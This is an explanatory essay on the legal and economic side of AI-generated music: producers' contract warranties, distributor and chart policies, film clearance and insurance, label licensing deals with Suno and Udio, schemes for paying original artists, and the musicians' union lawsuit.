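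A producer who uploads an unreleased drum part for Suno to build on gives the company a permanent licence to use and adapt that part, including for its AI models, and to pass the licence on. If he later sells a label exclusive rights to the track, he will be promising exclusivity he can't fully give, because Suno already has rights to the drum part.

### Promises to the label

A label buying a beat normally has the producer promise that it is original, infringes nobody's rights and contains no unlisted samples. The producer also agrees to cover the label's losses if any of these promises is false. Labels and lawyers wrote such clauses for old records and live musicians, and the clauses don't fit a generated loop well.

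A producer could argue that a generated loop doesn't belong on the contract's list of samples, because it takes no sound from an existing record. If the contract also says that he personally created all the music, that promise is harder to defend. He also cannot transfer exclusive rights in a loop that nobody owns. A careful contract would require him to disclose the generator, limit his promises to the parts he made, and state who pays if the loop turns out to copy a song.

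Without such a clause, nearly all the risk falls on the producer. If the loop contains an old Motown melody and the label settles with the publisher for $60,000, the producer owes the label that amount. If he is on Suno's Pro plan, he could recover at most $100 from Suno, and would probably get nothing, because Suno never promised that the loop was safe to use. Terms.Law found no plan that includes protection against other people's copyright claims.

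Missing copyright doesn't necessarily deter labels. Talisha Jones, a poet, writes the lyrics for Xania Monet, an R&B singer who exists only as Suno output. Music Business Journal reports that Hallwood Media signed the act for $3 million in 2025, after other labels also bid. Jones presumably owns her lyrics, as Willonius Hatcher owns the words of "BBL Drizzy", but the music may have no owner.

### Who has to be told

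Most rules about AI music concern fully generated songs, so they often don't clearly cover a rap song over a generated loop. The rules also change quickly. Believe, a French company that distributes music for independent artists and labels, blocked songs made with Suno in April 2026. Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026) reports that by September Believe was Suno's partner and was contributing music from willing artists to Suno's models. Believe might by then have accepted a song it had rejected in the spring.

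In the autumn of 2025, Spotify did not require artists to disclose AI use and said it didn't police the tools they used. It announced support for voluntary credits that show whether AI made the vocals, the instruments or the post-production. These would suit a record with a generated loop well, since they could credit AI for the instruments and a person for the vocals. Deezer labels only songs made entirely by AI.

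Saving Country Music's *Billboard Must Address AI on the Charts NOW* complained in December 2025 that Billboard had neither barred AI songs from its charts nor given them a separate chart. The radio company iHeartMedia, by contrast, had decided not to play AI-generated music. The article proposed that Billboard at least disclose which songs are 50% or more AI. That threshold would need a definition, because the loop in the earlier detection example made up only 14% of the song's sound energy but might contain every chord.

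European law requires generator companies to put machine-readable marks in their output. Services already on the market in August 2026 had until December 2 to comply, Music Business Worldwide reported. Suno has said it will work with distributors to detect fraud and misuse, so a distributor may eventually find out about a generated loop that the producer never mentioned.

No single rule covers every outlet, so a producer delivering a record should ask the label and distributor for their current policies in writing. The producer should also keep the prompt, the original download, the date, the model version and the invoice. Suno's *Who owns my songs after I cancel my subscription?* recommends keeping invoices in case a distributor asks for proof.

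### Film, television and Castle's argument

The most demanding customers are film and television companies. Before a broadcaster or streaming service accepts a programme, the producers usually have to show who owns each piece of music and buy errors and omissions insurance, which covers claims that the programme infringes someone's rights. Castle, writing about music supervisors, who choose and license the music, says that insurers now ask about AI and that nearly all their procedures make it very hard to use a generated track. He gives no figures or examples, so it is uncertain how often insurers refuse. A production that cannot get insured may lose an instalment of its fee.

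Castle argues that a generated track is harder to clear than a conventional sample. Someone who samples a 1973 record can ask its label and publisher for permission, but someone who uses a generated loop doesn't know which recordings the model learned from, because the company hasn't published a list. Any of those recordings' owners might object later, and nobody can identify them without a lawsuit. Ordinary rules for shared copyrights don't help, since they assume known owners with definite shares. A supervisor therefore doesn't know whom to ask for permission and can't give the insurer reliable information.

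But nobody needs permission when nothing protected has been copied. If a loop shares only a style with old soul records, the producer has no rights to clear with their owners. If it contains somebody's melody, the producer can tell from the melody whom to ask. Any claim the other owners have over training is against Suno, not the makers of a film that uses the loop. Castle weakens his case by blurring the distinction between training on a recording and copying it in a loop. He also says that theft by Anthropic and Meta has been "proven in court" under cross-examination, although neither of the leading book cases went to trial and both judges found the training itself to be fair use.

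However, the reply helps only someone who knows that nothing was copied. A musicologist can compare a loop with well-known songs but not with every obscure record in the training data. Insurers cover human composers even though they also copy by accident, as George Harrison did. But a composer signs a promise of originality and can be held to it, whereas Suno refuses to make one. Castle is therefore wrong that every generated loop has hidden owners whose permission is needed, but right that such a loop is harder to insure.

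His solution is a generator trained only on owned, licensed or public-domain music, with records to prove it, checks of its outputs for similarity to existing songs, and a company that pays if something goes wrong. He doubts that such a model would be cheap or versatile enough to compete with hiring a composer. Suno's newest models don't meet this standard. Suno says it trained them on licensed Warner music and its own users' data, but those users could have uploaded or imitated anything, and Universal and Sony dispute that the training was fully licensed. A film company could ask the rapper for a version with the loop replaced by hired musicians. The musicians would need to play something new, because replaying the loop would repeat any melody it had copied.

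### How it goes wrong

Claims that two recordings match usually come from software such as YouTube's Content ID. It compares uploads with recordings that rights holders have submitted, and it can send a song's advertising income to whoever submitted the matching recording. If two producers release songs with the same generated loop, the one who submits his song first may start collecting the other's money. The notice shows which seconds match. If those seconds contain only the bare loop, neither producer is likely to have exclusive rights to it, and YouTube requires exclusive rights for material in Content ID. The other producer can dispute the claim, at his own expense, by showing his record of downloading the loop. A match that includes a tune from a 1973 record is a much more serious problem.

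A refused registration normally starts with questions from the Copyright Office. Allen did not mention AI when he applied, but the Office already knew about his image because it had won a prize at the Colorado State Fair, according to The Fashion Law's *Copyright Office Doubles Down on AI Authorship Stance in the Midjourney Case*. A hit rap song that people have publicly accused of using AI could attract the same attention, while an obscure album track might be registered without questions. The applicant can usually solve the problem by excluding the generated parts from the claim, but this is harder if her lawyer has already sued someone for copying the generated loop.

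When a distributor or streaming service withdraws a release, the song disappears from the service or the artist gets a message about a policy or complaint. A song withdrawn for breaking a distributor's AI policy may be acceptable elsewhere, but one withdrawn over a copyright complaint should stay down until somebody has checked the loop. Castle warns that anyone who reuses the track after such a complaint may look like a deliberate infringer, who faces far higher damages than someone who made an innocent mistake.

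A dispute over the split may not arise until the song earns money. Suppose a rapper and a producer agreed to share the composition equally because she thought he had composed the music. She then learns that a generator composed it, and decides he should get only 20% for his drums and editing. If the composition has earned $4,000, they are arguing over $1,200. If he registers 50% with a royalty society and she registers 80% for herself, the shares add up to 130%, and the society may hold the money until they agree. ASCAP, BMI and the Canadian society SOCAN announced in October 2025 that they accept partly generated songs but not wholly generated ones. The song can therefore be registered, but that policy doesn't determine the producer's share.

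The claimant could also be a Suno user who was never at the session. If the producer made his loop by remixing that user's song, the user may have a claim to half of whatever copyright exists in the loop. A May 2026 version of Suno's terms, recorded by ConductAtlas, made remixes a joint work "owned jointly and equally". The producer would have had no permission to sell the loop, and the first sign of the problem would be a message from the other user.

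## Whether AI licensing pays the original artists

A producer who generates a soul loop with AI doesn't pay the owners of any old record, but since late 2025 some AI companies have been paying labels and publishers to use their music. In total, these payments could exceed what the owners lose in sample licences, but much of the money will probably go to different people.

A sample licence covers one identified record and one new song, while a training licence covers a whole catalogue and an unlimited number of future songs. In the earlier worked example of a sample licence, two bars of an obscure 1973 record earned its owners $12,400, and a bigger hit would have earned them more. Under a training licence, the AI company pays a lump sum or a share of its revenue, and somebody then has to divide that money among thousands or millions of recordings.

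The payments also don't grow when a song made with the generator does well, because Suno claims no share of what paying users earn. If Suno gave rights holders 30% of its revenue (an invented figure), a subscriber who paid $10 and generated 500 songs in a month would bring them 0.6 cents per song. A soul record that deserved a tenth of the credit for one of those songs would earn 0.06 cents, however many streams the finished rap track got.

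### What the labels have agreed

Universal became the first major label to settle when it reached a deal with Udio in October 2025. Universal Music Group (2025) announced a "compensatory legal settlement" and new licences for its recordings and compositions. Its artists and songwriters can opt in and be paid for both training and outputs, according to Music Connection. The companies did not disclose the financial terms or the deal's length, according to *Universal Music Group and music generator Udio struck a deal*.

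Warner settled with Udio the following month, in a deal that also covers recordings and publishing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Warner Music Ends IP Suit With AI Song Generator Udio* (2025). Days later it settled with Suno. In Warner Music Group's announcement, chief executive Robert Kyncl said artists and songwriters could opt in to the use of their "name, image, likeness, voice and compositions in new AI songs". Recordings aren't on that list, so a singer may be able to keep her voice out of generated songs but not her records out of the training data.

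BMG licensed music to Suno in August 2026, although it had never sued the company. The deal covers artists and songwriters who choose to take part and settles Suno's past use of BMG's music, according to Music Business Worldwide's *5 things to know about Suno’s BMG licensing deal, download caps, watermarks*. The distributor Believe followed in September.

Universal still has no agreement with Suno, but it has licensed Spotify, Nvidia and the start-up Klay. Universal Music Group (2026) also announced a licence for ElevenLabs, an AI audio company, to build a platform where fans can remix songs by participating artists. The platform had no name or release date in September and will be separate from ElevenLabs' existing music generator, according to ArtistDirect's *Universal Music Group Teams With ElevenLabs to Launch Fan-Focused AI Remix Platform* (2026).

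Sony has not settled with Suno or Udio. The News International's *Sony Music joins AI policy group despite legal battles* (2026) reported that Sony joined an AI policy coalition in September 2026, five days after suing Suno for the second time.

| Deal | Music covered | Artists' choice | What is known of payment | Can audio leave the platform? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal and Udio (October 2025) | Recordings and compositions | Opt-in | Settlement, then money for training and outputs | No |
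| Warner and Udio (November 2025) | Recordings and compositions | Opt-in | No amount published | No |
| Warner and Suno (November 2025) | Recordings and compositions | Opt-in for voice, likeness and compositions | Share of revenue | Yes, within limits |
| BMG and Suno (August 2026) | Recordings and compositions | Opt-in | Payment for past use, then a share of revenue | Yes, within limits |
| Believe and Suno (September 2026) | Music from artists it distributes | Opt-in | Share of revenue | Yes, within limits |
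| Universal and ElevenLabs (September 2026) | Songs by participating artists | Opt-in | "Fair" compensation promised | Platform not yet released |

These deals cover only part of the soul music that producers like. Warner owns Atlantic, which released Aretha Franklin's best-known records, but Universal owns Motown. Suno's product chief, Jack Brody, says the training data for its version 6 models includes nothing from Universal or Sony, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music, BMG* (2026). Those labels dispute this, as Campbell reported. If Brody is right, Suno owes Motown's musicians nothing for version 6, even when a loop sounds like Motown. Suno also used data from its own users, but says this data showed which of two versions they preferred and was not audio they had uploaded.

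It also isn't certain that Atlantic's soul records are in the training data. Suno has not said which catalogues it used or how much of them (Constantin, 2026, *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue*).

### Licensed music that cannot leave the platform

Universal calls its approach a "walled garden", meaning people can make music on a platform but can't download it or release it elsewhere. Udio gave its users 48 hours to retrieve their old tracks before the restriction took full effect. Universal's digital chief, Michael Nash, argued that users would otherwise take an artist's music and brand and make songs that compete with that artist on Spotify. Music Business Worldwide's *Artist representatives launch ‘Say No To Suno’ campaign* describes his position and Warner's similar restrictions at Udio.

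A service like this is of little use to producers who need a sample, because they have to get the audio into their own software. They could record Udio's output as it plays, but they wouldn't have permission to release it.

Udio's licensed service, reportedly called Starstruck, will make users choose a particular artist and recording before they generate anything, so Udio will know whom to pay, much as with a sample licence. But the music has to stay on the platform. The participating rights holders will own the results, according to press reports cited in the American Federation of Musicians' *First Amended Complaint and Jury Trial Demand* (2026), so a producer who hired a band to replay something from Starstruck would still need permission.

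Users can take audio off Suno, and version 6 added tools for sampling and for isolating parts of a song. But a prompt for slow soul from 1971 doesn't name a record, so it is unclear which artists should share the licensing money.

Paul Sinclair, Suno's chief music officer and a former Warner executive, argues that closed systems limit how people engage with music, though Suno profits from open ones. A producer who can't download from Udio can use Suno instead, so Universal's restrictions protect its sample licences only if other generators adopt them too.

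### Three ways to divide the money

Suppose the company behind an AI music generator pays a label $10 million to use 1 million recordings for a year. A soul singer made 20 of them in the early 1970s. Producers have sampled her for decades, but her recordings get only 500,000 of the catalogue's 50 billion streams that year. Suppose also that a reliable test could measure how much each recording influenced the generator's output, and that her recordings accounted for 0.02% of that influence because many users ask for soul.

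The table assumes that the label passes on half. The last column shows how large the label's pool would have to be for her to receive $2,900, the amount the featured singer got from one sample licence in the better case of the earlier example.

| Rule | Her share | Paid for her records | She receives | Pool needed to match one sample licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 0.002% | $200 | $100 | $290 million |
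| Streaming share | 0.001% | $100 | $50 | $580 million |
| Measured influence | 0.02% | $2,000 | $1,000 | $29 million |

Equal shares are easy to calculate and check, but they pay as much for a forgotten outtake as for a classic. They also reward labels for adding filler to the catalogue.

That rule is convenient because labels already have the streaming figures. But it bases payment on what people listen to now, and a record can be very useful to producers without being popular. For a payment under this rule to match a single sample licence, the label's pool would have to be nearly twice the $300 million in annual recurring revenue that Suno reported in February.

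Paying by influence would suit this singer best, but only if someone can measure that influence. A label could partly approximate it with its own clearance records. If the label set aside $1 million for recordings that producers had sampled, and she accounted for 20 of its last 10,000 cleared samples, her recordings would earn $2,000. This method would miss artists whom producers sampled without clearance, unless the label also used a database such as WhoSampled.

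### Tracing a loop to old records

The most direct way to measure a record's influence is to train the generator again without it. If the new model finds the same loop much harder to produce, the record mattered. In symbols, the influence of recording *i* on an output is

influence of *i* = error without *i* − error with *i*,

where the error measures how badly each model predicts that output. For a catalogue of 1 million recordings this would mean training 1 million extra models, which nobody can afford.

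Researchers therefore use approximations. One method, called influence functions, calculates how the error would change if a recording counted slightly less in training. In another, called unlearning, researchers alter the trained model until it gets worse at producing the loop, then check which training recordings it has also become worse at predicting. Sony's AI researchers tried unlearning on a text-to-music generator in 2025 and reported that it could work with a large training set. They could test whether the results were consistent, but showing that they are correct is much harder because it would require the retraining the method is meant to avoid.

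An easier approach is to search the training data for recordings that sound like the output. This doesn't require access to the model's internals, but resemblance doesn't prove influence. A generator that never trained on Motown could have learned the style from Motown's many imitators, so the search might credit the wrong people.

Crediting individual recordings is especially difficult in soul because so many of its records share musicians, studios and rhythms. If 500 recordings contain much the same guitar pattern, removing any one of them from the training data hardly changes the model. Each would therefore get almost no credit, even though the model could not have learned the pattern without the group. Measuring the group's influence and dividing its share among the 500 would be fairer, but someone would have to decide which records belong together.

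Sampling adds another complication because the producer may keep two bars of a three-minute generated song, and the records that influenced the whole song may not be the ones that influenced those two bars. Suno may never find out which bars the producer used.

### Whether this is new income

Kyncl told Warner's staff that its artists and songwriters would share in revenue from Suno's paying subscribers, according to Axios' *Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters* (2026). He called this a new source of income from people making music as well as listening to it, and he expects it to grow as other services offer remixing.

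He has a good point about the total. Most Suno subscribers were probably never going to license a soul sample, so a share of their fees is money sampling would not have brought in. If Suno passed on a third of its $300 million, rights holders would get $100 million a year, as much as the high estimate of lost sample income given earlier. The real loss is probably far smaller, so labels and publishers as a group could gain more than they lose.

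It is much less clear what the artists will get. Brody said the partnership would earn money for Suno's partners from the day version 6 launched, according to Engadget's *Suno trained its v6 AI music models*. But Constantin reports that artists will be paid only after the launch of a product that doesn't exist yet. Warner and BMG say they will compensate artists and songwriters, but neither has disclosed how it will divide the money or how much individuals will get, according to MusicRadar's *Suno has rebuilt its AI music models from scratch with licensed music*.

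Brody also told Music Business Worldwide that the purpose of the partnerships is to create new products with artists, not to acquire training data. Products that let fans remix a favourite song will mostly earn money for artists with many fans. A singer whose last album came out in 1975 may get very little from these products, even if their recordings contributed to the training data.

Suno also argues that more people should be able to enjoy making music, and in Music Week's *Suno rolls out new generation of AI music models* it gives this as its reason for starting the company. Willonius Hatcher's "BBL Drizzy" is a good example. But this benefits the people who use the generator and doesn't pay the people whose records made it possible.

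### The musicians' union against the labels

The American Federation of Musicians sued Universal and Warner on June 5, 2026, over their AI licences. The suit relies on a "new use" clause in the union's contract with the labels. The clause covers records made under the contract since January 1954, so it could apply to a good deal of 1960s soul.

Under that clause, a label that uses an old record for a purpose the contract doesn't cover has to pay the musicians who played on it what they would earn under the union agreement for that purpose. A label that licenses an old record for a film, for example, would pay the union's film rates. For some uses, including video games, the contract instead sets the payment as a percentage of the licence income. The label also has to tell the union which recordings it licensed, to whom and for what use. The union says that Universal and Warner have neither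 paid nor provided this information.

Universal replied that the clause is "a rate-conversion provision, not an open-ended royalty provision". No union agreement sets a rate for AI training, so in Universal's view the clause gives the musicians nothing. Warner accused the union of using the court to gain an advantage in current contract negotiations, in which AI is a central issue. Music Business Worldwide's *US musicians’ union files amended lawsuit against Universal and Warner* quotes both replies.

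Universal's argument about payment is fairly strong, because the amount owed under the clause depends on another agreement. The union's demand for information looks harder to dismiss, since a label can name the recordings it licensed without knowing what it owes for them. The union also accuses the labels of hypocrisy, because they said in 2024 that AI music would harm human creators. Those statements are embarrassing for the labels, but they don't show what the contract means.

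Judge Edgardo Ramos was considering the labels' motions to dismiss in mid-September, according to *AFM Union Battles UMG and Warner Over AI Licensing Payouts* (Houghton, 2026). If he lets the case continue, the labels may have to disclose their AI deals and every recording they handed over. The public might then learn how much old soul music is in the licensed training data.

A win could be worth more to session players than any of the three rules above. If the parties agreed to treat training as a new session for each recording, at the 2026 minimum of $488.29 per player, the labels would owe about $19.5 million for 5,000 recordings with eight players each. A bassist who had played on 100 of them would get $48,829. The contract doesn't set that rate for AI, but a fixed fee could suit players who have no share of the copyrights.

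### "Where's my cut?"

Songwriters want to know what happens to the money that AI companies pay for past copying. Tiffany Red, who wrote "Replay" for Zendaya while signed to Universal, asked Planet Money what percentage of a settlement she would get if the song had been in the training data.

An opt-in applies only to future use, so it doesn't answer her question. A songwriter who doesn't opt in could still have a claim to money for past copying. The Music Artists Coalition, which campaigns for musicians, says it isn't against AI but wants clear terms, consent and compensation.

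In June 2026, The Atlantic released a tool for searching more than 21 million tracks in datasets that AI developers have used, according to Paste Magazine's *Artists speak out against their catalogs being used to train AI*. SZA searched for herself and found 238 songs. She was certain that some were unreleased, though guest appearances, remixes and duplicate files could also raise the number. The results don't prove that Suno, or any other particular company, trained on all 238.

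SZA told other musicians that nothing could justify supporting AI. She said Black artists had no protection and were "the easiest to steal from" (Allen, 2026, *SZA Urges Black Musicians to Reject AI*). She also said she had never heard "a white AI song". That can't be true of AI music in general, since Nashville songwriters use Suno to make country demos. But many Black soul musicians did sign away their rights for little money, so they have less power to object or bargain now.

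Finding a song with the tool may support a demand for payment, but it doesn't show what the song is worth. If AI companies paid $100 million, divided equally among 21 million tracks, each track would earn $4.76. SZA's 238 tracks would earn $1,133 before her labels and co-writers took their shares. At that rate, an artist who followed her advice and refused would give up little money.

### Singers and players of the 1960s and 1970s

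Many of the people who made old soul records have no rights to license or withhold. The Temptations sang "My Girl", but Universal has the copyright (Lee, 2025, *Universal Music Group reaches settlement with AI startup Udio*). Robert White of Motown's house band played the song's famous opening guitar part but had no songwriting credit. Universal could ask the group's surviving members and heirs to opt in without contacting White's family.

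A featured singer may at least be owed royalties, but the amount depends on the wording of a contract written before streaming existed. The label might pay her 5% if it treats AI income as record sales, or half if it treats it as licence income. On the $2,000 that her records earned under the influence rule, she would receive $100 at the lower rate or $1,000 at the higher one. Eminem's early producers won a similar dispute over downloads in 2010, when a federal appeals court held that their contract entitled them to the higher licence rate.

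For songs copyrighted before 1978, American law generally lets the writer or certain heirs end an old transfer of rights 56 years after the copyright began, if they give notice in time and the song was not work for hire. A songwriter who sold a 1970 song could therefore recover the American rights from 2026 and decide whether to license it for AI. Performers have no equivalent federal right in recordings made before February 15, 1972.

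A singer who does own her old recordings may be able to license them through a distributor. The Believe deal is one example. In another, the distributor Symphonic agreed in November 2026 to license music to the AI company Sonilo. It promises artists compensation, but Hypebot's *AI Companies Want Independent Music. This Time, They're Asking Permission* (2026) says questions remain about royalties, consent and creative control.

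For everyone else, a rule that pays artists regardless of their old contracts would help most. American law already has one for internet radio, where 45% of the recording royalties go to the featured artists, 5% to funds for session musicians and backing singers, and the remaining half to the label or other owner. Under the same rule, the singer in the example would receive $900 of the $2,000, despite her 1973 contract, and the funds would receive $100.
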